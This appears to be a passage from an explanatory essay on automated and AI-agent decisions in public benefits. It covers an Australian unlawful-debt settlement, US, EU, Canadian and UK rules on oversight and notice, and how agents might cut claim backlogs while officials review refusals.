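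In 2021, the judge who approved a class-action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

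The software did what its designers intended, so better software would not have prevented the error. A policy check with the same rule would have approved every debt. Checking a few hundred cases against real payslips early on would have exposed the error, and so would requiring the agency to stop and review its method after losing several appeals on the same point. In 2023 a royal commission recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules.

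### Rules now in force

The White House budget office set the main rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, which can include decisions on federal benefits. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and keep suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

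The memorandum is weaker on notice. The 2024 version required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, but the 2025 version that replaced it does not. Other laws often still require notice of the decision itself, but a claimant who does not know that software calculated the amount may not think to question the calculation. The phrase "principal basis" is also open to dispute, since an officer may formally decide each case and still accept nearly everything an agent recommends.

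The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess eligibility for essential public benefits, reduce or reclaim those benefits, or help judges research the law and apply it to the facts. Software that only does administrative work for a court, such as numbering documents, is generally not classed as high-risk. Public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

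These duties begin on 2 December 2027, the same date as for credit scoring, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

Canada and the UK have general rules on automated decisions that also cover AI agents. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels. At every level they must tell people about the automation and how to challenge a decision, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more fully automated decisions than before, but people subject to a significant automated decision must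 still be told about it and be able to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Canada's approach suits agents better than a rule that covers only fully automated decisions, because it is based on the consequences of a decision as well as the degree of automation. Under the narrower rule, an agency could avoid most duties by having an official approve each decision without reviewing it.

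### Backlogs and late payments

All these safeguards take time, and delay also does harm. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. Many were already seriously ill, so a faster decision would not have saved most of them, but some went without money they were entitled to. Strict identity checks can also shut out honest filers. The US Patent and Trademark Office therefore publishes instructions for trademark filers who cannot verify their identity in time for a same-day deadline.

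An agency can reduce the delay by letting an agent approve clear claims and leaving refusals to staff. Suppose an office receives 1,000 benefit claims a week and its staff can decide 600. After ten weeks, 4,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant will wait almost seven weeks. If an agent approves the 500 clearest claims each week, staff can decide the rest and reduce the backlog by 100 a week. If 2% of the agent's approvals are wrong and each costs $600 before somebody notices, the office loses $6,000 a week. An agent that refused 500 claims a week with the same error rate would wrongly leave ten families a week without money, and some of them would never appeal.

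An office that lets an agent approve payments automatically needs random checks, as with invoices below an approval threshold, to catch fraudsters who learn what gets through. An overpaid family may also have spent the money by the time the office finds the mistake. Demanding all of it back would put the family in debt for the office's own error, so the office should decide beforehand which of the agent's mistakes it will write off.

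For refusals, reductions and debts, an agent can collect the evidence and draft the letter, and an official can check the case before the letter goes out. Payments should normally continue until the person has had a chance to reply. The agency will never recover some of this money, but people who were entitled to their benefits can keep paying their rent.
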